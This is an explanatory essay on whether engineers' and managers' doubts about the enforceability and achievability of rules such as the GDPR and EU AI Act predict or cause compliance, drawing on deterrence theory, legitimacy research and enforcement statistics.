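# Do practitioners' doubts about whether rules can be enforced predict how well they comply?

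## Kinds of doubt about a rule, and what counts as compliance

Regulatory compliance means doing what a rule requires. A law on data protection or artificial intelligence takes effect only through practitioners, meaning the engineers, product managers, privacy staff and safety researchers who put it into practice. Practitioners often doubt these rules. Some think nobody will ever check whether they comply, and others think compliance is impossible. Researchers in criminology, psychology and software engineering have asked whether people with such doubts comply less, and whether the doubts are the reason. A regulator who thinks the doubts reduce compliance has grounds to spend money on changing them, for example through more inspections or better guidance. If the doubts are only a symptom of something else, that spending will do very little to improve compliance.

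A developer works at a small company that makes a fitness app. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, forbids the company to keep personal data for longer than it needs them. The app's servers hold five years of users' location records, and the developer knows that deleting the old ones would take about a day, but thinks no regulator will ever inspect the code or the servers. That belief might make the developer less likely to delete the records. But the developer might delete them anyway because a leak would be awful for the users, or might leave them only because the manager has assigned other work for every day until spring.

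### Two doubts inside one word

If a researcher asks this developer whether the deletion rule is feasible and the developer says no, the answer could express either of two beliefs. An enforceability belief is an estimate of how likely it is that somebody will detect and punish a breach. An achievability belief is an estimate of whether a team can meet the rule at all with the time, tools and guidance it has. "Regulatory feasibility" is a handy umbrella term for both, but a survey question that uses it won't show which belief a respondent is reporting.

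A practitioner can easily hold one of the two beliefs without the other. Deleting old records from a private server takes a day, but an outsider can't see whether it happened. Parental consent is closer to the reverse. *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance* (Alomar, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a service aimed at children relies on consent, the GDPR accepts it only if the service can verify that a guardian gave it. Anyone with a phone can find out in minutes that an app has no such check, but building one that a determined child can't get round is much harder.

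Enforceability has several parts. Parker and Nielsen (2017), in *Compliance*, offer a checklist of 14 questions for working out why people do or don't obey a rule. One question covers the capacity to comply (money, time, expertise, decent management systems). Separate questions cover the risk of inspection, the risk that an inspector would detect the breach, and the risk of a sanction after detection. If the fitness-app developer puts these risks at 1 in 50, 1 in 2 and 1 in 4, the chance of punishment through inspection is 1 in 400. A colleague who agrees about detection could reach the same figure by thinking inspections fairly common (1 in 4) and fines for small firms very rare (1 in 50). News of extra inspections might worry the developer but not the colleague. Parker and Nielsen also stress that perceived risk often influences behaviour more than real risk does, so a heavy penalty won't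 deter people who have never heard of it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Reducing the Risk of Policy Failure* (Parker, 2000), an earlier report for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out three conditions for compliance: people must know and understand the rule, be willing to follow it, and be able to. Inspections and sanctions address willingness, while technical help addresses ability. If a team doesn't know how to verify a parent's consent, fining it may only produce a document describing a check that doesn't work. A guidance booklet won't help a developer who already knows how to delete a record.

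One doubt can also lead to another. Someone who thinks a rule is impossible to follow will probably assume that everybody breaks it, and might reasonably conclude that no authority could punish them all. Researchers therefore have to ask about each belief separately, even when the two occur together.

### The GDPR and the EU AI Act

The GDPR has applied since 2018. It requires organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU to have one of six legal grounds for doing so, and to build data protection into their systems from the design stage. A data protection authority (DPA), the public body that enforces the law in a country or region, can investigate a company and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), in July 2026 EU legislators were still considering a proposal to amend the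 GDPR.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties such as risk management and record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk, for example software that ranks job applicants. An amendment of July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (reported by the trade publication ComplexDiscovery when the member states approved the text). National authorities share enforcement with the European Commission's AI Office, whose role the amendment expanded (law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

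Nobody can breach the high-risk duties until those dates, so a study can compare practitioners' doubts about the duties with their plans and preparation, but not yet with their compliance.

### Four measures of compliance

In the case of the old location records, a researcher could ask the developer "Do you intend to delete them?" (stated intention) or "Do you delete them?" (self-reported behaviour). The researcher could also ask for the company's written deletion policy (paperwork), or get access to the server and look (observed behaviour). The four answers may differ, and the researcher can find out whether the records are gone only by looking at the server.

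Researchers rarely observe compliance directly. In *A systematic literature review of how cybersecurity-related behavior has been assessed*, Kannelønning and Katsikas (2023) found 24 relevant articles, 22 of which relied mainly on people's assessments of themselves. The other two used objective data, but one of them inferred opinions from facial expressions, which falls short of observing whether people follow a rule.

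The other study, *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues, 2020), took place in hospital networks in the eastern United States. A security company sent staff a fake phishing email (a message that impersonates a trusted sender) and recorded who clicked the link. About six weeks later the staff received a survey, and the researchers analysed 397 responses. Employees who felt they had the training, knowledge and resources to follow the security rules, which is close to an achievability belief, also stated a stronger intention to follow them. That intention had no significant link with clicking, but workload did, with staff who felt more rushed being more likely to click. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested behaviour with one email, measured intention with a single question, and included only about 13% of the people they approached in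 the analysis. Intentions may count for more elsewhere, but a study that measures only intention does not measure compliance.

Self-reports get closer to conduct, but they have their own problems. In *From Regulation to Engineering*, Ayalon, Toch and colleagues (2026) draw on a 2020 survey that asked 156 US developers how often they used practices such as restricting access to personal data. Developers who rated the GDPR as more important reported more of these practices. Importance is neither of the two doubts, since a developer can think a law matters a great deal and still expect no inspection. One of the statements meant to measure importance was that the workplace had collected less personal information since the GDPR. That describes a practice, so part of the association may come from the questionnaire itself. Ayalon and colleagues also acknowledge that what developers report may differ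 from what they build.

People misreport partly because the truth is embarrassing, and a method called "randomised response" can reduce this problem. *Explaining Regulatory Non-compliance* (Elffers, van der Heijden and Hezemans, 2003) analysed answers about two Dutch laws that researchers had collected this way. In a simple version, each respondent privately tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads and always says "yes" on tails. Suppose 60 out of 100 people answer yes to "Have you broken this rule?" About 50 of them said yes because the coin landed on tails. The other 10 are among the roughly 50 people who answered truthfully, so the estimated rate is 20%, but nobody can tell from a yes whether that person broke the rule. The method doesn't correct wrong answers from developers who don't know what the software does.

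This kind of ignorance also affects paperwork. Google requires Android developers to fill in a privacy label listing the data their app collects and shares. Alomar and colleagues tested 7,377 children's apps by running each for ten minutes with automatically generated taps and recording its network traffic. Some labels didn't match the traffic, often because developers had misunderstood or misconfigured ready-made code from other companies. In a follow-up survey, 60% of the developers who responded did not use technical testing tools to work out what the label should list. Researchers use the term symbolic compliance for cases where an organisation produces the documents a rule requires without changing the practice the rule is meant to change. A wrong label could be a case of symbolic compliance or an honest mistake, and an inspector can't tell which from the label alone. Testing the app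 is also limited, because ten minutes of random tapping will miss data that an app sends only after a login. Alomar and colleagues call their findings potential violations, since network traffic doesn't settle every legal question.

Even a perfect measure of compliance would not fully capture safety practice, the protective work people actually do, which can fall short of a rule's purpose or go well beyond its text. Parker points out that full compliance achieves little if the rule prescribes a technology that doesn't solve the problem. Kempe (2024) interviewed 15 people who work in software for *Regulatory Compliance within the Software Industry*. One manager said, "Compliance is necessary but not sufficient." Another participant, at a large international company, said its internal policies are usually meant to exceed legal requirements. Seven of the 15 described compliance with laws and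 standards simply as a condition of entering the market. In such a business, customers who won't sign without a certificate do much of the enforcing, so a practitioner could believe the regulator can't enforce the rule and still comply in full.

### Predictor and cause

Doubt predicts compliance if knowing who has doubts helps somebody guess who complies, and it causes non-compliance if removing it would change what people do. The invented numbers below describe 100 software teams, half of which doubt that anyone will enforce a rule.

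| Team's budget | Doubters who comply | Non-doubters who comply |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Large | 8 of 10 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| All teams | 20 of 50 (40%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

Doubters comply as often as other teams with the same size of budget, 30% of the time when the budget is small and 80% when it is large. The bottom row shows a lower overall rate for doubters (40%, against 70% for the rest) because 40 of the 50 doubters have small budgets.

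A regulator could still use doubt to decide which teams to inspect. An inspector who visits only doubters will find a breach in 60% of visits, twice the rate among the other teams. But if budget explains the whole difference, persuading all 50 doubters that enforcement is real would leave the number of compliant teams at 55. Giving every small-budget team a large budget would raise it to about 80.

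Resources are a plausible third factor in real life. Horstmann and colleagues (2025), in *"Sorry for bugging you so much."*, note that fines hit smaller companies harder and that these companies often can't afford privacy experts. Franke and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance*, summarise earlier research in which larger organisations felt confident about complying with the GDPR while smaller ones struggled with its breadth and ambiguity. Size also affects whether managers have heard of a rule. Parker cites a 1994 evaluation of Norwegian health, safety and environment rules in which 43% of managers in smaller companies had never heard of the rules two years after they took effect, compared with 6% in large companies. Managers who don't know a rule exists have no doubts about it, but they probably don't follow it.

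But the same table would also fit an explanation in which the doubt came first. Managers who expected no enforcement may have seen no point in paying for privacy work and cut the budget. Doubt would then reduce compliance through the budget, and a researcher who compared only teams with equal budgets would miss that effect. Behaviour can also change belief, because breaking a rule without getting caught tends to lower a person's sense of the risk (the experiential effect). And a team that has failed to comply has an obvious motive to call the rule impossible. A table of beliefs and behaviour from a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

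### Whose belief, and an ideal study

The fitness-app developer's belief may not be the one that matters. Kempe's interviewees described lawyers going to product teams with questions when the GDPR arrived, and companies weighing the cost of a new requirement against its benefits. The data protection officer (DPO), who oversees an organisation's GDPR compliance, advises on such decisions but usually doesn't set the budget. *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (Iwaya et al., 2022) cites research on Danish IT companies that found managers and engineers misaligned over security and privacy measures. An engineer's doubt probably matters most where the engineer has some freedom to decide, such as whether to spend a slack afternoon on the old records.

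Surveys of "developers" tend to group managers with engineers. In Ayalon and colleagues' sample, 30% were ordinary members of a development team, 29% led one, and 11% headed a development organisation. Rank had no significant effect on how much privacy practice people reported. But a manager's beliefs could still matter more than an engineer's, even if both groups report the same amount of practice on average.

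An ideal study would start with one specific rule, such as a requirement to delete old records. Researchers would separately ask each team's engineer and manager how likely they think inspection, detection and punishment are. They would also ask whether the team has enough time, tools and guidance to meet the rule. They would record the team's budget, the size of the company, and any past breaches or inspections. Six months later, auditors who had not seen the answers would check the same teams' servers.

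Jalali and colleagues handled two of the hard parts well by observing behaviour and matching it to the same people's survey answers. But they recorded the clicks before asking the questions, so the answers could not strictly predict the clicks. This order was sensible, as it was meant to keep the survey from distorting the clicks. Researchers who ask first need another way to deal with that distortion, perhaps by burying the questions in a longer survey and auditing some teams that never received it.

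Even this would show only whether doubt predicts compliance. To find out whether doubt affects compliance, researchers would have to change people's doubts. They could send a letter announcing inspections to a random half of the teams and, in a separate draw from all the teams, give half practical help with deletion. They would also need to ask about beliefs again after sending the letter, because a letter can improve compliance just by reminding people that the rule exists.

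## How a belief about enforcement could change a decision

A letter announcing inspections can frighten a team into complying only if someone on the team considers the risk of punishment when deciding what to do. The standard model of such decisions comes from economics. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending the same time and money on something else. In this model, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, and they break the law because what they stand to gain and lose is different.

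### The expected penalty

In Becker's model, the number of offences depends on the probability of conviction, the size of the punishment, and a catch-all variable for all other influences, such as a person's willingness to break the law. A simplified version for an organisation measures everything in euros and assumes that the organisation cares only about average outcomes, so a 1% chance of losing €5 million is as bad as a certain loss of €50,000.

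Complying with the rule costs the organisation an amount c. Ignoring the rule saves c, but brings a penalty F with probability p, which costs pF on average. Ignoring the rule also means giving up d, the value the organisation puts on complying for other reasons, such as a sense of duty, its reputation, or customers who insist on it. The organisation therefore complies when

c < pF + d

or, rearranged, when p is greater than (c − d) / F. The p in this formula is the probability the organisation believes in, which may be far from the true one.

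Suppose a system that deletes old personal data would cost a company €200,000, and the company expects a €5 million fine if the authority punishes it for not having one. If the company has no other reason to comply (d = 0), the threshold is 200,000 / 5,000,000, or 4%. A manager who puts the risk at 5% will pay for the system, and one who puts it at 3% won't. Now suppose that complying would also win the company a contract worth €180,000 in profit. The risk of a fine then has to justify only the remaining €20,000, so the threshold falls to 0.4%. Even a manager who strongly doubts enforcement might put the risk higher than that.

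As in the fitness-app example, p is a product of separate risks. A manager who puts the chance of detection at 20%, and the chance of a sanction after detection at 20%, gets a p of 4%. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) asked the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes about the two chances separately. They also pointed out that multiplying is a problem when the chance of a sanction is zero, because the product is then zero however likely detection is, yet getting caught may be unpleasant even without a sanction.

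Because of this problem, the formula should split reputation into two parts. The first is the damage from a scandal, which depends on the chance of detection because a scandal happens only if someone discovers the breach. If the company thinks a discovered breach would cost it €1.5 million in lost customers, a 20% chance of discovery means an expected loss of €300,000, which is enough to justify the deletion system even if the manager is sure that no fine will follow. The second part is the business the company gains by complying, for example from a customer who demands an audit certificate before signing. This part belongs in d because the company benefits whether or not anyone finds a breach.

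A 4% chance of a €5 million fine and a 1% chance of a €20 million fine both cost €200,000 on average, but a cautious company will probably fear the larger fine more. Becker showed that the probability and size of a punishment are interchangeable only for people who are indifferent to risk. *OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries* (1990), a study of 6,842 US manufacturing plants, found that the probability and amount of a safety penalty had unequal effects on injuries, which suggests that the two aren't interchangeable in practice. A researcher who asks practitioners only about the size of fines therefore hasn't measured their beliefs about enforceability.

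### Where the belief makes a difference

If d is greater than c, the company complies even when it is sure that nobody will punish it. If c is greater than F + d, the company breaks the rule even when it is sure of punishment, because paying the fine is cheaper. The belief can change the decision only when c is between d and F + d. The table shows four invented companies that each expect a €5 million fine if the authority punishes them.

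| Cost of complying (c) | Other value of complying (d) | Threshold for p | Complies if it believes p is 1%? | Complies if it believes p is 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | €0 | 4% | No | Yes |
| €200,000 | €180,000 | 0.4% | Yes | Yes |
| €200,000 | €250,000 | None | Yes | Yes |
| €6 million | €0 | Above 100% | No | No |

Only the first company changes its behaviour when its belief rises from 1% to 5%. A survey might cover 400 companies, 100 like each row, with half of each group believing 1% and half believing 5%. Half of the companies that believe 1% would comply, compared with three quarters of those that believe 5%, and the whole gap would come from the first row. If only 10 of the 400 companies were like the first row, and the rest were spread evenly over the other three, the gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to 2.5. The survey could easily miss a gap that small, even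 though belief determines whether those 10 companies comply.

So beliefs about enforcement should predict behaviour mainly in the middle range, where the costs and benefits of complying are close. This makes the theory rather hard to refute unless researchers also measure c and d, because anyone who finds no link between belief and compliance can otherwise say that the people in the sample were outside that range.

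Braithwaite and Makkai tried to test this. They used government inspectors' ratings of each home on 31 standards of care, along with the directors' own ratings, and sorted the standards into high, medium and low cost. Deterrence should have been strongest in the group whose costs and benefits were closest to balance. A higher perceived chance that the state government, which had kept some older powers alongside the national inspectors, would detect breaches went with better compliance in all three groups. Of the 174 other tests, 5 were statistically significant, fewer than the 9 or so expected by chance alone if the tests were independent.

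The result counts against the theory, but not decisively. Braithwaite and Makkai describe many of the directors' cost estimates as wild guesses. The directors also had little doubt about enforcement. On average they put the chance that the national government would detect a home failing six standards at 76%, and the chance that it would then cut off all the home's funding at 42%. With risks that high, most homes may have been so far above their thresholds that slightly more or less fear would change nothing. However, Braithwaite and Makkai looked for a curve that flattens out as the perceived threat grows and didn't find one.

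Research on computer security has also given mixed results. *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research* (Siponen, Soliman and Vance, 2022) counts 67 empirical studies, of which 26 fully supported the idea that sanctions deter, 27 partly supported it and 14 did not support it. Studies would give mixed results like these if they sampled people at different distances from their thresholds, but also if they covered different kinds of rule. Siponen and colleagues point out that employees may see no harm in a weak password or a visit to a news site, and may not accept that such things deserve punishment.

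### Other explanations of compliance

Almost any motive can go into d, which makes the formula flexible but not very informative. It doesn't explain where d comes from or what would raise or lower it. Several theories from psychology and sociology do explain this, and each predicts something that deterrence alone does not.

A developer who deletes old records from a server that no outsider will ever see is acting for some reason other than the chance of being caught. In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, Tyler (2005) calls following a rule when nobody would detect a breach "voluntary deference". Tyler explains it by legitimacy (the belief that an authority is entitled to have its rules obeyed) and by a match between the rules and a person's own moral values. Tyler argues that both grow when people think the authority follows fair procedures, which psychologists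 call procedural justice. In two studies Tyler cites, one of corporate bankers and one of a varied sample of US employees, these values influenced rule-following more than sanctions did. Most of the evidence is employees' accounts of their own behaviour.

A researcher could separate legitimacy from deterrence by studying duties that nobody can check from outside, such as deleting old records from private servers. Suppose a data protection authority starts consulting companies before it issues guidance but does not increase inspections. If companies then delete more old records, legitimacy is a better explanation than deterrence. If the authority instead doubles its inspections and companies improve only what inspectors can see, deterrence is the better explanation.

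Tyler also argues that surveillance can signal mistrust and so weaken people's commitment. In that case, monitoring that raises p can also lower d. For example, a company with c = €200,000, F = €5 million and d = €160,000 that believes p is 1% complies, because €50,000 + €160,000 is more than €200,000. Heavier monitoring then raises its estimate of p to 2% and the expected penalty to €100,000, but the staff resent the monitoring and d falls to €80,000. The total is now €180,000, so the company stops complying even though it expects a larger penalty.

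Both theories did badly in a later test on the nursing homes. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) compared inspectors' ratings from two inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months apart. Neither the directors' overall sense of fairness nor their fear of sanctions predicted which homes improved. Directors' sense of having had some say in the inspection process, one component of fairness, did predict improvement. Homes also improved more when their inspectors reported using a lot of praise. Directors with more say might have talked inspectors into better ratings, but Makkai and Braithwaite think this less likely because independent raters agreed closely with the official scores.

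Another explanation is that developers follow social norms, doing what their colleagues do or approve of. Grasmick and Bursik (1990), in *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice*, asked a random sample of adults about three offences. People who expected to feel ashamed, or expected legal penalties, said they were less inclined to offend, while the results for embarrassment in front of others were less clear. The study measured intentions rather than behaviour. An experiment on norms could tell a random half of developers, truthfully, that most similar teams delete old records. If those developers then delete more while their estimates of p stay the same, the norm explains the change. The researcher has to ask about p again because a team that hears that everybody keeps old records may reasonably conclude that nobody gets fined for it.

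Enforcement can also change what firms do without making them more afraid of punishment. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, surveyed the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 US firms. Nearly two thirds said their firm had reviewed or changed something after hearing about a penalty against another company. Respondents who could describe particular cases were more likely to report such a step, but those who saw a higher risk of detection and a fine were not. Thornton and colleagues suggest that most of the firms were already trying to comply, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that competitors who cut corners would not get away with it. They also suggest that many firms obey a new rule without working out the odds of a penalty, much as a driver in a strange city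 obeys the speed limit.

If reassurance is the mechanism, managers' compliance depends on how likely they think other companies are to get caught cheating. A survey could ask managers separately how likely their own firm and a competitor would be to get caught if they broke the rules. Compliance should correlate with the answer about their own firm if deterrence is the mechanism, and with the answer about the competitor if reassurance is.

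The remaining two theories are closer to achievability because they concern whether complying is possible or worthwhile. In the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, the social pressure they feel, and their perceived behavioural control, which is their sense of how easy or difficult the action would be. Fear of a fine can shape their attitude, so the theory allows for deterrence, but it suggests that warnings will achieve little among people who feel unable to comply.

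The formula can represent this with one more probability. Suppose that €200,000 buys the company only a 50% chance of meeting the rule, and that the authority punishes a failed attempt as heavily as no attempt. The spending then removes only half of the expected penalty, so with d = 0 the threshold doubles from 4% to 8%. A company that doubts it can meet a rule therefore needs a stronger belief in enforcement before it will try, and one that sees no chance of success will spend nothing, even if it is certain of a fine.

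To separate perceived control from deterrence, a researcher could give developers practical training without mentioning inspections. If more of them complied while their estimates of p stayed the same, deterrence could not explain the change. But training may also make the work quicker, which lowers c and brings companies over the threshold even if nobody's confidence has changed. The researcher would therefore need to record both how long the work took and how confident the developers felt.

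Protection motivation theory, which psychologists developed to explain how people react to health warnings, focuses on the harm a rule is meant to prevent. It includes response efficacy, the belief that a recommended measure actually reduces the danger. A developer may be sure that deleting old records would limit the damage from a leak but that a consent pop-up protects nobody. This differs from doubting that a measure is achievable, since both may be easy. If the two measures also have the same cost, penalty and chance of detection, deterrence theory predicts equal compliance, while protection motivation theory predicts that developers will delete records more often than they add pop-ups. A researcher could also test the theory by showing developers evidence that a measure works, without mentioning enforcement, and seeing whether they use it more.

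### The engineer's calculation and the company's

A real company contains many people, each with their own p, F, c and d, rather than the single belief and decision assumed so far. GDPR fines normally fall on the company, not on the engineer who wrote the code. The engineer's penalty might be a reprimand, a lost bonus or, at worst, a lost job. The engineer's p may be lower than the company's, because managers may never trace the breach to one person. Or it may be higher, because a colleague who reviews the code may notice the problem long before a regulator does.

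Suppose the company from the first example believes its risk of a fine is 5%. The expected fine is €250,000, so the company ought to spend the €200,000. But building the deletion system would make the engineer miss a launch date and lose a €3,000 bonus. The engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that anybody will trace the missing system back to the decision not to build it, which would cost the engineer about €20,000 in earnings, an expected loss of €400. The engineer won't do the work unless professional pride or concern for users is worth at least another €2,600. An engineer can also be glad to do the work for the users' sake when the company won't pay for it.

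Thornton and colleagues' respondents saw a similar gap between companies and individuals. For a serious breach that the authorities had already discovered, 92% thought the company would more likely than not be fined. Their median estimate of the chance that the owner or operator would be fined personally was 40%, and they expected individual fines to be smaller, often by a factor of ten or a hundred. Engineers are further from legal liability than owners, so the gap is probably wider for them.

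Braithwaite and Makkai chose nursing homes partly to avoid this difficulty. Economists often assume that top managers know the company's risks and give orders accordingly, but in a large company middle managers may decide whether to follow a rule without top managers knowing. The nursing homes had about 40 employees on average, and 76% of the directors agreed that they had the final say on most decisions that mattered. Even there, the directors' beliefs had little connection with compliance. Surveys of executives at large software companies are less likely to find a connection, because many more people stand between the executives and the code.

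These people can still pass their doubts on to one another. In many companies no single person knows p, the overall chance of a sanction. Engineers know what an outsider could detect, while lawyers and data protection officers know more about how often authorities punish what they detect. Suppose an engineer tells a planning meeting that the chance of detection is 40%, and a lawyer says that a detected violation has a 20% chance of being sanctioned. Multiplying these gives 8%, well above the 4% threshold. If each of them halves their estimate, to 20% and 10%, the product is 2%. Neither estimate has changed dramatically, but the company now decides not to comply.

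The decision then sets the budget for other staff. A manager who believes p is 1% expects a fine of €50,000 on average, and may approve only that amount for a project that needs €200,000. The engineers correctly say that they can't meet the rule with this budget, so the manager's doubt about enforcement has led them to doubt that they can comply. A researcher who surveyed only the engineers would conclude that the company needed better tools or guidance, when the budget was small because the manager expected no inspection.

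Deadlines can have the same effect even when nobody refuses money. A product manager who thinks inspections are unlikely has little reason to delay a launch for the deletion work, so it moves to the next release, and perhaps the one after. Thornton and colleagues cite research in which companies genuinely committed to complying still broke rules because employees or departments faced conflicting pressures or misunderstood the requirements. In *Inside the Organization*, Spiekermann and colleagues (2019) list corporate deadlines and the market for personal data among the conditions that shape software engineers' work on privacy and security. This makes the route plausible, but it doesn't show that companies set these deadlines because they doubt enforcement.

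A team needs sign-off before it releases a product, so the approver's beliefs about enforcement also matter a lot. An approver who expects an inspection, and expects to be blamed for a breach, may ask the engineers to show that the old records are gone, while one who expects neither may accept a completed form. After a few releases the engineers will have learned that the form is enough, and they may stop deleting old records even if they think an inspection is quite likely.

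## How practitioners form beliefs about enforcement

An engineer can learn within a few releases how strict an internal approver is. A company may go years without hearing from a regulator, so its staff have to estimate the risk of punishment from whatever they come across, such as an inspection of their own company, news of a fine elsewhere, a colleague's story, or a report that the regulator is short of money.

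### What practitioners have to go on

A penalty against a practitioner's own company is their most direct evidence about enforcement. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, explains that a sanction matters partly because it changes people's estimate of how likely the next one is. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* gave hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act, and found that their experience of past penalties was an important influence on compliance. However, hypothetical choices are closer to intentions than to behaviour.

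A single penalty may not change a belief by much. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, estimated that an offender who commits one crime and is arrested will put the chance of getting caught 6.3% higher than without the arrest. More experienced offenders reacted less. This makes sense if people weigh new evidence against what they have already seen. For example, a privacy officer who has seen two inspections in 10 years might put the yearly risk at 20%. An inspection the next year would make it three in 11, or 27%. A colleague who has seen eight inspections in 40 years would also start at 20%, but an inspection the next year would raise the estimate only to 22%.

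News of penalties against other companies reaches more people, but much of the detail is lost. In Thornton and colleagues' survey of US environmental compliance staff, 89% could remember at least one fine against another company, but only 42% recognised a serious case that the US Environmental Protection Agency had publicised in their own industry. The median respondent could recall eight fines anywhere in the country over the past year or two, while Louisiana alone fined 31 companies in a single year. Most of the cases that respondents described involved large fines or prison sentences. Even so, 68% of those who estimated the fine in the publicised case put it at about a tenth of the actual amount.

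Knowing about such cases also had little connection with perceived risk. Respondents who could describe particular cases thought a fine was more likely after the authorities discovered a breach than other respondents did, but they did not think discovery was more likely. In most industries, estimates of the chance of discovery ranged from nearly 0 to 100% for the same hypothetical breach, so many respondents must have been badly wrong.

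Practitioners may pay more attention to whether a regulator seems active than to individual penalties. When Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, surveyed companies, 38% said they had made changes in the previous three years after hearing about its inspections, compared with 14% after hearing about penalties against other firms. Some may have had reasons other than fear, since 33% had made changes after hearing about its technical help. In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers of electroplating and chemical plants and found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any particular penalty. Small and medium-sized firms worried about enforcement much more than large ones did.

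Practitioners get some of their beliefs about enforcement from colleagues. Teenagers in high-crime neighbourhoods tend to rate the risk of arrest for theft lower if their friends steal more. In a software company, an engineer might mention that a previous employer kept every record for ten years and never had an inspection. If five people repeat the story, a listener may mistake it for five separate cases.

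Practitioners can also see a regulator's resources, but these are hard to interpret. The EU's data protection authorities had a combined budget of more than €320 million in 2022, double the 2016 figure, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*. But the EDPB (2023), the board that brings the national authorities together, reported that complaints and investigations were becoming more numerous and more legally and technically complex, so a bigger budget need not mean a bigger risk for any one company. The size of fines can also mislead. *Are data protection fines effective?* (Linkomies, 2025) cites a report by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that Ireland's authority had fined big technology firms more than €4 billion since 2018, of which the firms had paid €20 million, or about 0.5%. Practitioners' beliefs about enforcement will probably depend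 heavily on which of these two figures they have read.

### How well perceived risk follows actual risk

Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, tested whether people's estimates of punishment follow its actual level. They telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the US, asked how certain, severe and swift punishment was for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary, and compared the answers with official data. If residents were well informed, those in counties that punished more burglars, for example, should have given higher estimates for burglary. Of 20 relationships tested between perceived and actual punishment, 2 were positive and statistically significant, 1 was negative and significant, and 17 were not significant.

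*Deterrence and Macro-Level Perceptions of Punishment Risks* found that county averages of residents' beliefs were generally unrelated to actual punishment as well, so individual errors do not seem to cancel out. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) compared rankings instead of raw numbers and found that the perceived order of risks didn't match the actual one either. Rankings allow for people who misjudge percentages but still know which crime carries the higher risk, such as someone who says 90% for homicide and 60% for burglary when the true figures are 60% and 10%. The 2022 paper's data also came from 1,500 people in 54 counties, so it is probably a new analysis of the old survey and not independent evidence.

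Criminologists disagree about how much these results matter. Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, argue that no earlier study had found a link between actual and perceived risk, and that prominent reviews had dismissed this too quickly. Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, adds that research comparing crime rates with punishment levels assumes such a link exists. By contrast, Apel, in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concludes that people know the law's punishments imperfectly but do respond to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour relevant to them.

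These positions can be reconciled. Most residents never consider committing a burglary and have no reason to know how often burglars go to prison, but a commuter who speeds every morning will soon notice a new camera. A data protection officer is more like the commuter. Still, Thornton and colleagues' respondents, who were responsible for compliance at their firms, also got the numbers badly wrong. Practitioners probably notice a big change in enforcement close to them but miss a modest one elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to ask practitioners what they believe rather than infer it from official enforcement figures.

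### What the 1.3% figure measures

A practitioner who looks up the odds of a GDPR fine may find noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), which reports that on average 1.3% of cases before the national authorities ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. The advocacy group noyb, which brings GDPR complaints itself, calculated this from official statistics, counting both complaints and investigations that the authorities opened themselves. The share ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, so an estimate that is accurate in one country may be far too high or low in another.

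This figure is a share of cases, not of violations. Suppose that 10,000 companies break a rule and the authority handles 1,000 cases, of which 500 concern real breaches, each by a different company. If it fines 13 of those companies, it has imposed fines in 1.3% of all cases and 2.6% of those with real breaches, but on only 0.13% of the companies that broke the rule. Suppose instead that only 13 companies broke the rule, their customers' complaints led to 1,000 cases, and the authority fined all 13 companies. The share of cases is still 1.3%, but the share of violators fined is 100%. To calculate a company's risk of being fined, one would need to know how many companies break the rule, which can't be determined from official case statistics.

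The figure also leaves out other consequences. According to the law firm CMS, some authorities, such as Sweden's, focus more on consultation and on reprimands or warnings before they impose fines. In Ireland, 83% of the cross-border complaints the authority received ended in an "amicable resolution", according to a campaigners' report covered by Agence Europe. How seriously a company takes such outcomes may depend on whether it dreads any contact with the regulator or cares only about money.

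noyb contrasts Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued there that year. The fines amounted to 2.5% of the complaints Spain's authority received, but nobody has a comparable percentage for speeding, because most speeding never leads to a complaint. The comparison is better evidence of how many penalties an authority can impose when breaches are cheap to detect and prove. noyb also has a stake in the argument, since it campaigns for more fines, which data protection professionals told it influence even companies that don't receive them.

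Misreading the 1.3% could affect real decisions. The company in the earlier example would pay for a deletion system only if it thought its risk of a fine was above 4%. If its manager mistook the 1.3% for that risk, the company would not pay, even though its true risk could be well above or below 4%.

### When the doubt comes after the breach

The experiential effect occurs when getting away with a breach makes the risk of enforcement seem lower. Researchers who survey current beliefs and past behaviour can mistake this effect for deterrence, because in both cases the people who broke the rule report a lower risk.

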